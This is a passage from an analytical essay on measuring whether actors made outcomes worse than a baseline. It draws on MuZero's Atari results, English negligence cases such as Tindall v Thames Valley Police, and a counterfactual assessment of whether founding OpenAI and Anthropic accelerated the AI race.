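Human projects rarely offer so much repetition. The figure of 5.5 per cent is the probability of such bad results if only chance is at work, not the probability that only chance was at work. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* makes a similar objection to Yudkowsky's measure. If any real optimizer would have reached at least 100 bits, then an outcome of 10 bits is evidence *against* an optimizer, even though chance would do that well only once in 1,024 tries. Choosing between two explanations requires comparing how likely the result is under each.

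The base rate of each explanation also matters. One commenter on *“Pessimization” is Just Ordinary Failure* distinguishes noise from errors that point away from the truth, and thinks such errors are seldom predictably stronger than the pressure towards truth. On this view, movements that backfired usually just got unlucky and made one or two big mistakes.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1 movement in 10 has an error that makes 70 per cent of its results bad, and the rest are aimless, with bad results half the time. A movement with the error has a 38 per cent chance of getting at least eight bad results out of ten, seven times the chance for an aimless one. Such a record should therefore raise our odds of a systematic error from 1:9 to 7:9, a probability of 44 per cent. But if only 1 movement in 100 has the error, the same record leaves the probability below 7 per cent. I think the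 commenter is right that a few bad results shouldn't persuade anyone who starts out believing the error is that rare, though a long enough series should.

Counting results also misses the commenter's "one or two big mistakes". A movement that gets eight decisions right and two disastrously wrong scores well on this test but may still have a clearly negative gap overall.

Even this test fails if someone chose the cases because they backfired. Out of 100 aimless projects, about 50 will fall below the median. A critic who lists ten of those 50 has ten bad results out of ten. In a fair sample, chance would produce that only once in 1,024 times, but this list shows only that the critic selected bad results. Reporting the worst of many records has a similar effect. Among 20 aimless movements with ten projects each, the chance that at least one has eight or more bad results is about two in three.

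To avoid this, the critic has to choose the list of projects before checking the outcomes, for example by taking every project that one funder supported in a given year. The results must also be independent. If one recession ruined all ten projects, their failures count as only one instance of bad luck.

Skiing was picked for its result, as one of only two games out of 57 in which MuZero scored below random play with the usual starts. The failure still appears systematic because it recurred with different starts and different agents.

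### Why the comparison fails for founding a lab

Comparing the founding of an AI lab with random action requires a list of what the founders could have done and a probability for each option. No such list exists, whereas a program playing an Atari game can choose from at most 18 actions.

Suppose we give the founders five equally likely options: start a lab, join an existing one, lobby the government, teach, or do something unrelated. The probability of starting a lab is 20 per cent. But if we list ten cities where they could start it as separate options, the probability rises to 10 in 14, or 71 per cent, though the founders' situation hasn't changed.

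Choosing which options to list also involves unstated assumptions about competence. Yudkowsky observes that people give most of the weight to solutions that seem obvious to them, so a machine that misses those can seem "anti-intelligent" even when it does better than random noise. A critic who draws "random" plans only from sensible ones has the same problem, because the critic is then comparing the founders with fairly capable people.

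Including everything the founders could physically have done doesn't help, because almost all of it would make no difference to advanced AI. Random action then becomes nearly the same baseline as no action. The measure in bits can also give a high score to a trivial harm. If 990 plans in 1,000 change nothing, 5 help and 5 do harm, then even the least harmful of the 5 harmful plans gets −log2(5/1,000), or 7.6 bits, though it might have brought the technology forward by only an afternoon.

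The average has a different problem, which is that its whole difference from the no-action baseline can come from a rare event whose probability nobody can estimate. In the invented example of the group trying to buy time, the technology arrives after 12 years if the group never forms. Suppose that 999 random plans in 1,000 don't change that date, while one provokes a backlash that delays the technology by another 1,000 years. The average is then 13 years. If 1 plan in 100 had this effect, it would be 22. The median would exclude the backlash, but it is 12 years, the same as the no-action baseline.

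Yudkowsky writes that we cannot calculate exact optimization power for the vast majority of real problems, and he offers his measure as an ideal to compare practical methods with.

### A random action and a random substitute

A random action differs from the "random replacement" for an activist group in *“Pessimization” is Just Ordinary Failure* because chance picks the action itself, rather than who acts. Random replacements still have beliefs and skills, and they choose what to do. Drawing one at random from the plausible candidates gives a spread of replacement baselines.

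The two comparisons can give very different verdicts on the same result. Five learning methods that already existed when MuZero appeared have published Skiing scores:

| Possible substitute | Skiing score | MuZero's gap |
|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | −30,022 | +53 |
| PPO | −29,926 | −42 |
| DQN | −29,751 | −217 |
| Rainbow | −12,958 | −17,010 |
| Ape-X | −10,790 | −19,178 |

The test conditions differed somewhat, but three of the five substitutes did practically as badly as MuZero. MuZero scored only 217 points below the median substitute, which is ordinary failure on a scale where the human beat random play by 12,761 points, but it scored 12,870 points below random action.

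Comparing one plausible actor with the others tends to hide an error that most of them share. A researcher choosing between MuZero and R2D2 for this game in 2019 would have lost almost nothing by picking the worse one, even though pressing the buttons at random would have beaten both.

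## Police at an icy road: measuring against what others would have done

MuZero could be compared with its possible substitutes by subtracting published scores. When the actors are people, someone first has to work out who would have acted instead and whether they would have come. English judges face this problem when a claimant alleges that a rescuer did harm by coming.

At about 4.30 on a March morning in 2014, Martin Kendall skidded on black ice on the A413, a road in southern England, and his car rolled into a ditch. He had worked as a road gritter for ten years and recognised the danger to other drivers, so he waved at passing traffic to slow it down, then rang the police. The first officers arrived at 5.03, and he told them about the ice. They put out a "police slow" sign and swept up the debris, and an ambulance took Kendall to hospital. At 5.26 the officers drove off with the sign,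 leaving the ice as it was. Between 5.45 and 5.52, Carl Bird lost control on the same ice and collided head-on with Malcolm Tindall's car, and both men died.

Tindall's widow, Valerie, sued the police for negligence, the area of law that makes people pay for harm they cause by carelessness. The police asked for the claim to be thrown out before trial, so the judges assumed that the facts she alleged were true. She lost in the UK Supreme Court. Leggatt and Burrows (2024) gave the court's reasons in *Tindall and another v Chief Constable of Thames Valley Police*.

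### What the court compared

As a general rule, people are liable in negligence for making matters worse but not for failing to make them better. The same rule applies to the police as to a passer-by. Leggatt and Burrows call the officers' failure to deal with the ice "a serious dereliction of their public duty", and a disciplinary tribunal found two of them guilty of misconduct and a third of gross misconduct. But the claim for compensation depended on whether the officers had left drivers worse off.

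The judges compared the actual outcome with what would have happened if the police had never got involved. This is the no-action baseline, because it includes how everyone else would have responded.

It gives a different answer from a before-and-after comparison. The road was safer at 5.20, with blue lights flashing and a sign out, than at 5.30 with neither. But the police had supplied that protection, and removing it only restored the danger that would have existed without them. Judges had used the same reasoning in an earlier case, in which a highway authority had painted "slow" on the road before a sharp crest, the word had later disappeared, and a driver had crashed. They decided that the road had gone back to how it was before anyone painted it.

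The comparison also depends on what Kendall would have done if the police had not come. If he would have kept waving, Bird might have been warned, whereas in fact he was not. If Kendall would have left in the ambulance anyway, Bird would have had no warning either way.

### Why the claim failed

The court accepted for the first time a rule that textbook writers call the interference principle. If A knows, or ought to know, that B needs help to avoid some harm, and A has done something to put off or prevent someone else from helping, A must take reasonable steps to give B that help. The principle covers displacement, in which someone who would have acted does not because another actor is involved.

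Valerie Tindall therefore needed to show that Kendall would otherwise have gone on warning drivers, that the arrival of the police led him to stop, and that the officers knew or ought to have known it might do so. On the assumed facts, the court accepted the first two points. None of the officers had told Kendall to stop, but anyone in his position would expect the police to take over once he had told them about the ice.

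The third part was missing because nothing suggested that Kendall had told the officers about his warnings. According to the claim, he had told the call handler that he tried to flag down a van, but an injured man might do that to get help for himself. As far as the officers knew, he was "a victim, not a rescuer".

Katsampouka (2025), in *The Omissions Doctrine after Tindall v Chief Constable of Thames Valley Police*, welcomes the principle but suggests that the court should not have decided without a full trial what the police could have foreseen. Leggatt and Burrows thought it fanciful that new evidence would emerge after ten years, a complaints investigation, a disciplinary tribunal and an inquest. That is a good reason not to expect new evidence, but a trial can also change how a judge interprets existing evidence.

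The court decided only that the police could not be liable for making matters worse, because they could not have foreseen how they would do so. It did not find that they left the road no more dangerous than it would have been without them. Foreseeability affects blame, but not the gap between the outcome and the baseline. If Kendall would have got Bird to slow down in time, two people died who would have lived if the police had not come. By the police's own goal of protecting the public, that would be pessimization, although nobody at the scene could have known it.

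### A slow repair and a set of sprinklers

Two older cases show how the baseline separates a useless rescue from a harmful one. In December 1936, an exceptionally high tide broke through a river wall in Suffolk and flooded about 50 acres of pasture. The local catchment board, a public body with the power but no enforceable duty to repair such walls, tried to build straight across the gap. The trial judge thought this had only the remotest chance of working. The board closed the gap at the third attempt, after 164 days, when reasonable skill would have done it in 14. (Later judgments give 178 days. Since 178 minus 14 is 164, one figure may be the whole flood and the other the avoidable part.)

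The House of Lords, in *East Suffolk Rivers Catchment Board v Kent* (1940), nevertheless decided in the board's favour. The sea had caused the flood, and the farmers could not show that the board had added to their injury. The flooding lasted 150 days longer than it would have with an ideal repairer, but no longer than if the board had done nothing. The answer would change if a neighbour had been ready to mend the wall within a month but had gone home on seeing the board at work.

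In Basingstoke in 1990, firefighters did add to the damage. The sprinklers in an office building came on at 10.23 a.m., shortly before the first fire engine arrived. At 10.50, before the crews had found the seat of the fire, an officer had the sprinklers turned off, although nothing else was holding the fire back. It spread from one block to two more, and by 12.10 p.m. the building was a total loss. The Court of Appeal, in *Capital & Counties Plc v Hampshire County Council* (1997), held the fire authority liable. Turning off the sprinklers caused about £16 million of damage.

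Nobody knew the no-action baseline in this case. The trial judge could not say whether the building would have burned down completely if the brigade had never come and the sprinklers had stayed on. But he found that if the firefighters had left the sprinklers on and otherwise acted as they did, three-quarters of the first block and all of the other two would have survived. The Court of Appeal thought this was the right comparison, since firefighters who had arrived at a fire would have taken some action.

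But that comparison removes one bad decision and keeps the rest of the rescue, so it is close to the ideal baseline. The catchment board would have failed the same test, because the flood would have lasted 14 days without its bad choice of method.

The judges kept the two cases consistent by shifting the burden of proof. The firefighters had disabled a protection that was already working, so the fire authority had to show that the building would have burned down even if the firefighters had never come, and it could not. Courts need such a rule because they have to decide every case. Someone assessing an organisation's record can leave the verdict open, and should say so if the answer depends on who has the burden of proof.

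### How much of the actor to remove

The alternative in which the police never came is fairly clear. When an actor has been involved for years, it is harder to say how much of that involvement the alternative should leave out. Steel (2019) tests several possibilities in *Rationalising Omissions Liability in Negligence*.

One possible baseline is what would have happened if the actor had never existed. This fails if someone saves your life when nobody else would have, then carelessly runs you over years later. Without that person you would already be dead, so by this measure the collision leaves you no worse off, yet the driver should obviously be liable.

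Another option is to suppose that the actor vanishes at a particular moment. This handles the collision but fails when a donor's regular payments allow a brain surgeon to carry out extra operations. The donor misreads a newspaper article and cancels the payments, and a patient dies. If the donor had vanished just before cancelling, the next payment would have gone through, so the cancellation would count as making the patient worse off. But the donor seems only to have stopped helping.

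Steel therefore compares the outcome with what would have happened if neither the actor's body nor the actor's resources had been present at the time of the careless conduct. Without the donor's money, the patient would have died anyway. He adds that this holds only if the gift did not lead the recipient to refuse help from elsewhere. If the surgeon had turned down a second donor because the first was paying, the first donor's withdrawal would leave the patient worse off than if that donor had never given anything.

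### Who can be displaced

Kendall was a bystander, but Leggatt and Burrows see no material difference between displacing a person and displacing an object such as a sprinkler. The displaced helper can also be another organisation. In a 1997 case, the coastguard allegedly sent a Royal Navy helicopter to the wrong area while canoeists were in trouble at sea, and four children died of hypothermia. The coastguard would not have been liable for misdirecting its own helicopter, and the judge thought it nonsensical to treat the navy's differently.

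The result depends on who counts as the actor. If the coastguard and the navy are one rescue service, it bungled a rescue. If they are separate, the coastguard turned away a rescuer who might have arrived in time. Leggatt and Burrows treat the coastguard and the navy as separate because the two are distinct legal persons, and conclude that the 1997 decision was wrong.

Police can displace even the efforts of the person in danger to protect herself. Oxford Law Blogs' *Old Chestnuts, New Problems* (2025) discusses Joanna Michael, who rang the police at 2.29 one morning to report that her former partner had attacked her and was coming back to kill her. The police gave the call too low a priority and took 22 minutes to reach a house at most six minutes' drive from the nearest station. By the time they arrived, he had stabbed her to death. The Supreme Court rejected her family's negligence claim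 in 2015 because the call handler had not promised that officers would come quickly.

But if the police had never taken her call, she might have fled, barred the door or rung a neighbour. The article argues that the interference principle could have given the police a duty to protect her on this ground. No court investigated what she would have done, so her case illustrates how displacement might work but doesn't establish that it happened.

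### From replacement to no action

The replacement baseline is how drivers would have fared if Kendall had warned them in the officers' place. The no-action baseline is how they would have fared without the police, allowing for the chance that nobody warned them. The Supreme Court assumed that Kendall would have carried on warning drivers, so the two baselines are the same in this case.

The word "replacement" comes from baseball statistics, where analysts compare a player with a substitute a team could easily find for very little money. A player who contributes less than that substitute would is "worse than replacement", even if he is good by ordinary people's standards.

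If p is the chance that someone else steps in, then:

no-action value = p × (substitute's result) + (1 − p) × (result if nobody does it)

In the invented example of the group trying to buy time, the technology arrives after 10 years, and it would have arrived after 9 with the more excitable organisation in the group's place. Suppose that with nobody in the role it would have taken 15, and that the chance of a substitute was one half:

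0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 15 = 12

This is the 12 years used earlier as the no-action baseline. For other values of p, the baseline is 15 − 6p years, so:

gap = 10 − (15 − 6p) = 6p − 5

The gap is negative while p is below 5/6, or about 83 per cent.

| Chance of a substitute | No-action baseline (years) | Gap for an actual outcome of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | −5 |
| 1/2 | 12 | −2 |
| 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 9 | +1 |

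The group can therefore defend itself by pointing to the other organisation only if that organisation was very likely to act. Showing that it might well have done so isn't enough. The threshold is high because the group was only one year better than its substitute but five years worse than an empty role. In general:

threshold = (result if nobody does it − actual result) / (result if nobody does it − substitute's result)

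This applies when the actual result lies between the other two. If the technology had arrived after 8 years, the group would have done worse than both alternatives, whatever the value of p.

The average is also misleading, because if the group had never formed, the technology would have arrived after either 9 years or 15, never after 12. With p at one half, the group was equally likely to have gained one year or lost five, and nobody could find out afterwards which had happened.

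Several candidates can together reach a threshold that none reaches alone. If three organisations would each have acted with a probability of 45 per cent, independently of one another, the chance that at least one does is:

1 − 0.55³ ≈ 0.834

That is just above 5/6. But candidates are seldom independent. If all three would have needed money from the same investor, and that investor had a 45 per cent chance of funding them, the chance of any substitute would be at most 45 per cent.

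### When someone else would have done the same

When a substitute was certain to appear and would have done just as much damage, the gap between what happened and what would have happened otherwise is zero. Suppose a thief steals a bicycle at noon, and a second thief, waiting round the corner, would have taken it at five past. On the counterfactual comparative account of harm, the first thief has deprived the owner of only five minutes with her bicycle. Many people find this hard to accept, because he seems to have harmed her badly.

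The loss is overdetermined, and the first thief also prevented the second from acting, which philosophers call *preemption*. In Steel's example of two people who carelessly shoot someone at the same instant, both causes operate.

Defenders of the account can accept the verdict and explain away the intuition. The first thief did something wrong, violated the owner's rights and deserves punishment, and we may be mistaking these facts for a large harm. But the second thief did nothing to the bicycle, so the owner has lost it even though neither thief alone has done her much harm.

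One way to recover the missing harm is to judge the pair together, as with the two organisations that each brought the technology forward by two years. This is less convincing for the thieves, because the second never got his chance and may not have known about the first.

Other philosophers compare the theft with a day on which nobody steals the bicycle. That gives the intuitive answer, but they must then explain why the baseline excludes the waiting thief but includes Kendall, a waiting helper. Counting only the substitutes who would have helped makes almost any intervention look bad.

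Steel tries to avoid the problem in the shooting case by describing the damage more precisely. Even if both bullets hit the same part of the body, each probably injures some small area that the other misses, so each shooter caused some damage that the other did not. This may be enough to establish liability, but it does little to help measure the loss. We can say that the first thief caused "the theft at noon" rather than "the theft at five past", but the theft still happened only five minutes earlier than it otherwise would have.

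A more radical reply is to count an act as harmful if it causes a bad state, whatever would have happened otherwise. Steel describes a man who rescues an unconscious swimmer from drowning but throws her into the air to get a dramatic video, and her head hits a pipe, causing a severe brain injury. Steel counts the injury as damage even though she would have died without the rescuer, but he notes that calling it damage does not entitle her to substantial compensation. Applied generally, the reply awkwardly implies that a surgeon who saves a patient's life by amputating a leg has harmed the patient.

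For measuring pessimization, accepting the small gap seems best, because the purpose is to find out how much difference an actor made. But the waiting thief doesn't excuse the first thief's character. Ngo's claim that some people can't be trusted with great power is about how they behave as well as how much difference they made, so showing that someone else would have done the same addresses only part of his claim.

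### What has to be estimated

A claim about substitutes needs evidence that a particular person or organisation would have acted. Valerie Tindall's lawyers also argued that, without the police, the fire service would have stayed and kept drivers safe. The fire crew were at the scene and had the equipment, but that did not make them likely substitutes. Their leader described their job as checking on Kendall and his car, and according to Tindall's own legal claim, they left because they had done so. There is much better evidence that Kendall would have acted, because he had already begun warning drivers before the police came.

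To warn Bird, Kendall would also have had to still be by the road at least 42 minutes after the first officers arrived. He was in pain, and the ambulance might have taken him away even if the police had never come. If there was only a 40 per cent chance that he would have stayed that long, then p was 0.4 when Bird approached, even if Kendall had sincerely meant to stay.

It is also uncertain how well he would have warned other drivers. According to the claim, the van had slowed but not stopped. He told the call handler that other vehicles were "just driving past", and he was standing in the dark without a sign. He hoped to persuade drivers to stop and help him, and he might have fetched the warning triangle from his car's boot, but the car was in a ditch with its doors partly jammed. A man waving his arms may still make a driver brake. The Supreme Court never had to decide whether he would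 have prevented the crash, because the claim had already failed.

Finally, the estimate has to allow for the actor's effect on the substitutes. The police had displaced the one person who was willing to warn traffic on the A413, so someone who drove along it at 5.40 would have found nobody doing so and might have concluded that nobody was willing to. Looking at who had begun to act before the actor arrived, and why they stopped, gives a better estimate of p than counting who is left.

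An actor can also create substitutes. In the invented example, investors attracted by the group's warnings might fund a rival. Those investors might never have become interested without the group, so the rival's existence would be weak evidence about p, even if it looked like proof that someone else would have filled the role.

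## The founding of OpenAI and Anthropic

Before OpenAI had hired anyone, its founders were already considering who else might develop AI if they did not. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up funder Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk to say he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If AI was going to be developed anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". The exchange is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection of messages made public through Musk's later lawsuit and OpenAI's blog.

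In 2021 a group of people who had left OpenAI founded Anthropic. The founders of both companies defended them with much the same replacement claim, that since somebody was going to build powerful AI, it had better be somebody careful.

### From DeepMind to OpenAI

Google had bought DeepMind, which was trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), in 2014. OpenAI later defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Some of DeepMind's founders worried about the dangers of AGI. Shane Legg had given talks warning about it before he co-founded the company, according to Ngo in *What just happened?*.

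Musk heard about the danger of AI partly from DeepMind. Ben Hoffman's essay *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* (2017) quotes an account of Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's head, visiting Musk's rocket factory. Musk said that a colony on Mars would give people a refuge from a rogue AI, and Hassabis replied that the AI would follow them there.

In court in 2026, Musk traced OpenAI to a different conversation. In his account, which is only one side of the conversation, Google co-founder Larry Page said it would be fine for AI to wipe out humanity so long as AI survived, and called Musk a "speciesist" for objecting. Aaj News' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* reports that Musk said he wanted the opposite of Google, which to him meant "an open-source nonprofit".

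OpenAI launched on 11 December 2015. Musk had insisted on announcing a commitment of $1 billion, because $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending. According to OpenAI's own account, reported in Fortune (2024), it raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors as a non-profit. On the morning of the launch, before it was public, Altman heard that DeepMind was preparing "massive counteroffers" for OpenAI's recruits. The next day, OpenAI raised the whole founding team's salaries by $100,000 each.

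Three weeks later Musk received an email arguing that publishing AI research openly would not solve the safety problem and might increase the risk to the world. A court exhibit in Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) identifies the sender as Hassabis. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, told Musk that the worry was a "hard takeoff", in which an AI suddenly becomes far more capable. Publishing everything might then help someone unscrupulous with a lot of hardware to build an unsafe AI. Musk replied "Yup" to Sutskever's view that OpenAI should share everything for the time being, because it helped with recruitment, but become less open as it got closer to building AI.

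Hassabis had a competitor's reasons for wanting OpenAI to change course. Even so, a well-informed person had told OpenAI's founders within a month how they might be making matters worse, and they had discussed it. They therefore could not use the defence that worked for the police at the icy road, who had no way of knowing this about their own actions.

They soon decided that donations could not pay for the work. In March 2019 OpenAI set up a company that limited its first investors' returns to 100 times what they put in. Altman testified that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise enough money, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Arab News' *Musk testifies at OpenAI trial it’s not OK to ‘loot a charity’* reports that OpenAI's lawyer told the jury the change was critical to keeping up with DeepMind.

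Musk sued in 2024, accusing OpenAI of betraying its founding mission. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that a jury found on 18 May 2026 that he had waited too long to sue, and that the judge accepted the finding and dismissed his claims. Goldman's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) notes that the jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its original non-profit structure. Musk said he would appeal, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*.

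The case therefore produced a lot of evidence about the founding but no judgment of it. The emails are more useful than the testimony, because their writers did not yet know what they would need to justify. But OpenAI and the lawyers on both sides helped decide which emails became public.

### What Google was building

In the no-action baseline, OpenAI's founders never start it. Many of its staff would have worked for its richer competitors instead. Musk recruited Sutskever from Google. Of the other early recruits, one had an offer of $250,000 a year from DeepMind, and another had a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook's AI lab. For its first few years, OpenAI may even have slowed Google down by hiring some of Google's best people.

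OpenAI's own leaders gave a reason to think its absence would have made little difference. In July 2017 Sutskever argued that once researchers have enough computing power to run the relevant experiments in a week or so, they find the right algorithms. He estimated that Google Brain, another of Google's AI groups, had about 100,000 GPUs, the chips mainly used to train AI. Facebook's lab had 15,000 to 20,000, and OpenAI had 600. If hardware determines how fast AI advances, Google would soon have found the right algorithms without OpenAI.

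But Google had more than 160 times as many chips as OpenAI, and OpenAI still moved first on large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and are the basis of today's chatbots. Ngo, who joined DeepMind in 2018, remembers that the few people there who thought seriously about AGI expected it to come from agents that learned in virtual worlds. DeepMind paid relatively little attention to GPT-1 and GPT-2, OpenAI's early language models. It evidently had the means to build something similar but was pursuing another approach.

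According to Ngo, Geoffrey Irving's arrival from OpenAI changed this. Ngo quotes Sebastian Mallaby's book *The Infinity Machine*, which describes Irving urging his new colleagues to do better because a race had begun without DeepMind realizing it. In 2020 Irving and a colleague started work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model.

If Mallaby and Ngo are right, Gopher is weak evidence that Google would have headed the same way without OpenAI, because a man who had learned about the race at OpenAI helped to start Gopher. DeepMind had also borrowed from OpenAI earlier. In July 2017, Sutskever told Musk that DeepMind had used one of OpenAI's published algorithms to teach simulated figures to run and jump over obstacles.

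All this makes it more likely than not that OpenAI sped up the arrival of large language models, but it is much less certain by how much. Ngo's memories are mostly of DeepMind, and Google Brain had its own researchers and far more chips. Nobody has established how much later Google would have built and released comparable models if OpenAI had never existed. The delay could plausibly be anywhere from months to several years.

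The random-action baseline gives no answer here, because nobody can list what the founders might have done or say how likely each option was.

### Who else could have played the part

A replacement baseline needs a role. In his first email, Altman mentioned the role of being first to build AGI, for which Google was the obvious candidate, and implied a second role, being a serious rival to Google. Musk testified that in 2015 Google had all the money, computers and talent for AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

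Plenty of rich people or technology companies could have funded a rival, since OpenAI raised about $135 million as a non-profit. In 2016 Microsoft offered it $60 million of computing for $10 million. Researchers were scarcer. Altman hoped to hire many of the top 50 or so, and in early 2016 his co-founder Greg Brockman could name the two best scientists in the field whom OpenAI had not yet hired. Facebook had researchers and chips, but its head, Mark Zuckerberg, called Musk's fears about AI "hysterical". Musk started another AI company, xAI, but only in 2023, after OpenAI had shown what was possible.

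So without OpenAI, Google might well have had no safety-minded rival for years. This weakens the defense that someone else would have done what OpenAI did. The stronger Musk's case that only OpenAI could stand up to Google, the less likely it is that another lab would have taken its place, and the more responsibility OpenAI bears for the resulting competition.

The question is whether OpenAI is a better candidate than Google to build AGI first. OpenAI's founders mainly feared that Google would control AGI alone. Yet in September 2017, less than two years after they started OpenAI, Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that they shared his fear of an "AGI dictatorship" under Hassabis, but that the company structure he was proposing could let him become a dictator himself. In the same email, they told Altman that they couldn't fully trust his judgement because they didn't understand what he wanted.

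### The case that OpenAI made things worse

Hoffman argued that OpenAI did harm whether or not its research was relevant to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

If OpenAI mattered at all, it made an arms race more likely. DeepMind had been far enough ahead of everyone that it could have stopped to check its work before doing anything really dangerous. With a credible competitor close behind DeepMind, each company might skip precautions for fear that the other would get there first. OpenAI's published results also helped anyone else who wanted to join in, however careless they were.

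Hoffman thought it more likely that the research was irrelevant and did harm by drawing resources away from relevant research. The Open Philanthropy Project, a foundation, had just given OpenAI $30 million, the foundation's largest grant ever, in return for a seat on the board. According to Hoffman, this was more than its recent grants to four AI-safety organisations combined, and the foundation wanted influence over OpenAI and did not think it was short of money. Hoffman worried that OpenAI would also take up the time of people who cared about safety, and that newcomers would mistake work on making AI more capable for the main effort to make it safe.

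Since OpenAI's research turned out to be highly relevant, the argument about racing is now the more important one. It assumes that DeepMind would have kept its lead, which is plausible, and that it would have used that lead to be careful, for which there is little evidence. Ngo recalls that Legg founded both a safety team at DeepMind and a secretive team to build AGI, which some of his colleagues nicknamed the "danger team".

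The argument also depends on how suddenly AI improves. Hoffman conceded that gradual progress might leave plenty of time to correct mistakes, and Ngo thinks events have supported predictions of a more gradual takeoff. If he is right, the race would be less dangerous than Hoffman feared, though it could still do harm.

Andrej Karpathy, a researcher who had left OpenAI for Musk's car company Tesla, suggested another way OpenAI could backfire. In January 2018 he wrote to Musk that OpenAI could not raise enough money to compete seriously with Google. If it kept publishing anyway, it might be "making things worse", because Google could copy any advance and apply it on a far larger scale. Hoffman, by contrast, feared that OpenAI was a strong competitor. His objection gained force when OpenAI went on to raise billions, while Karpathy's no longer applied because it had assumed that OpenAI could not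 raise enough.

OpenAI's leaders did plan for a possible race. Brockman wrote in 2018 that "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies". The company's charter, published that year, promised that if a safety-conscious project with compatible values came close to AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing and help it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The promise could have removed much of the danger, but OpenAI would have had to decide that a competitor deserved its help, and its founders had started it because they distrusted the leading candidate.

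People worried about AI rarely argued about this in public, and Ngo finds few discussions from before ChatGPT launched in 2022. Besides Hoffman's essay, the most notable he mentions are an objection by the blogger Scott Alexander and a partial defence of OpenAI by Jacob Hilton, who worked there.

The verdict depends on the goal. Altman wanted somebody other than Google to be in the lead, and by 2020 DeepMind was following OpenAI into language models. By that goal, the outcome is probably better than it would have been without OpenAI. But OpenAI also said in its charter that it was concerned about a competitive race without time for adequate precautions. By the goal of avoiding such a race, the outcome is probably worse, because more companies are now racing and OpenAI's founding led to at least one of them.

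### From OpenAI to Anthropic

Dario Amodei joined OpenAI in 2016, rose to vice-president of research and was a key architect of GPT-2 and the much larger GPT-3. eWeek's *Inside the AI Breakup That Turned Into a $300 Billion Rivalry* reports that he fell out with Altman over principles. He left, and Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic began with seven former OpenAI leaders.

Anthropic argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused companies at the frontier than to leave the frontier to other developers. This argument has the same form as Altman's, except that the other developers now include OpenAI.

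Ngo objects that Amodei's racing at OpenAI played a big role in creating the problem that he now claims to be solving by racing at Anthropic. Amodei had pushed OpenAI to build larger language models, partly on the grounds that safety research needed them. In 2019 he told the journalist Karen Hao that he wanted a model strong enough for "a meaningful conversation about human values" (Ngo quotes this from her book *Empire of AI*). He then led the effort to train GPT-3 on 10,000 GPUs.

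The disagreement is partly about where the baseline starts. If it starts in 2021, when GPT-3 already existed and OpenAI was going to continue, a second, more careful company could look like an improvement. If it starts before GPT-3, Amodei's whole record counts, including the competition that made Anthropic seem necessary. The later baseline is right for judging the decision to found Anthropic, which could be sound even if the founders should not have brought about the situation they faced. The earlier one is right for judging Amodei.

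### A guess of three to five months

In 2023 a critic and a supporter of this strategy debated it online. The supporter had proposed that a successful, careful AI lab could reduce the danger. He thought its effect on the race was small because so many companies were already competing.

The critic replied that hardly any were. Google had not been a serious competitor for the previous seven months, so only OpenAI and Anthropic had released models at the frontier. Without Anthropic, OpenAI could have kept offering ChatGPT for longer, and then GPT-4, its next model, without extra tools. Instead it had to respond each time Anthropic offered something new, such as a model that could read far longer documents. The critic guessed that over nine months Anthropic's existence had led to two significant new features and shortened the time left before transformative AI, AI powerful enough to change the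 world profoundly, by 3–5 months. Most of that estimate came from his belief that OpenAI had released ChatGPT and GPT-4 earlier because of Anthropic. He expected the reduction to grow, since earlier products attract investment and talent sooner, and AI speeds up AI research.

The supporter argued that releasing a product three months early does not necessarily bring transformative AI forward by three months. If OpenAI had held ChatGPT back, it and its main competitors would have continued their research, and GPT-4 would have been just as impressive when it appeared, but governments would have started paying attention later. An early release matters a lot if investment mainly needs time to build up after a shock like ChatGPT, and much less if investment follows what the best models can do. He thought the truth was somewhere in between.

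The critic's figure is a guess, as he made clear. He gave no evidence that Anthropic affected when ChatGPT or GPT-4 was released, and the supporter made the stronger argument about how product dates relate to AI progress. But the critic was right that claiming "others would have done it anyway" requires knowing a great deal about what others would have done. Removing one of only two frontier companies would change the competition much more than removing one of ten.

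Even if the guess is correct, it does not settle whether Anthropic made things worse, because its safety work might be worth more than the lost months. Suppose, to take an invented figure, that AGI would have arrived in 60 months without Anthropic, and that preparation for it proceeds at a steady rate. If Anthropic's existence costs 4 of those months, its work must raise the rate for everyone by:

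60 / 56 − 1 ≈ 7 per cent

The figure is 5 per cent for 3 months and 9 per cent for 5 months. Increases of that size are possible for a large company that employs many safety researchers, but they would be very hard to measure.

The supporter added that he had been more negative about such a lab in mid-2022 because it might speed up the race. After ChatGPT appeared, he thought one more competitor would do less damage. That is a reasonable argument for continuing to run Anthropic in 2023, but it can't justify founding it in 2021, before the race that followed ChatGPT had begun.

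By 2026 Anthropic was openly competing to win. Asked in June about his break with OpenAI, Amodei said "We'll see who wins in the market" and in the court of public opinion (Business Today, 2026). Fortune reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Musk's AI company were all moving towards stock-market listings that observers expected to be among the largest ever. None of this contradicts Anthropic's argument, since a company needs a lot of money to stay at the frontier. But the argument holds only if Anthropic behaves better than whoever would have taken its place. The critic had warned in 2023 that a careful lab would find it hard to attract investors while calling loudly for a slowdown.

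Ngo credits Anthropic for not releasing its chatbot, Claude, before ChatGPT. He also writes that it has recently pushed hard to automate alignment research, which he expects to speed up AI in general much more than its supporters think. A substitute without Anthropic's concern for safety would probably not have held back its chatbot, but it is less clear whether it would have pushed as hard for automation.

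### Two labs and twelve months

Judging OpenAI and Anthropic one at a time could hide most of their joint effect, as with the two hypothetical organisations that each brought a technology forward by two years.

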